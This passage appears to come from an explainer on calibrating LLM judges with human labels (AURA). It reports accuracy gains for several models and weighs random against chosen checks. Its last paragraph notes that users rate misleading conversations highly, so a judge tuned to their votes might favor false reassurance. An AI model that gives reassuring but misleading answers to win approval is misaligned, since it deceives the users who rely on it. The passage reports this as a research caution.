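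On coding questions, AURA used about 101 human labels to raise GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, a net gain of about 97 correct verdicts out of 2,949. Four standard methods with 590 labels all made the judge worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, while the best standard method reached 59.2% with 1,777. The results for Qwen varied by almost ten points between runs.

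Choosing which verdicts people check made only a small difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA reached 66.9% accuracy when it chose the cases and 66.4% when it sent random ones. Random checks would also let the developer estimate the judge's error rate without bias, which is probably worth losing half a point of accuracy.

Both papers measure agreement with people's preferences between answers. Many of these preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the answer they like better. Such votes are a poor standard for harms that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them, so a judge corrected to match users' votes might favor false reassurance. The developer would need labels from doctors to audit medical answers.
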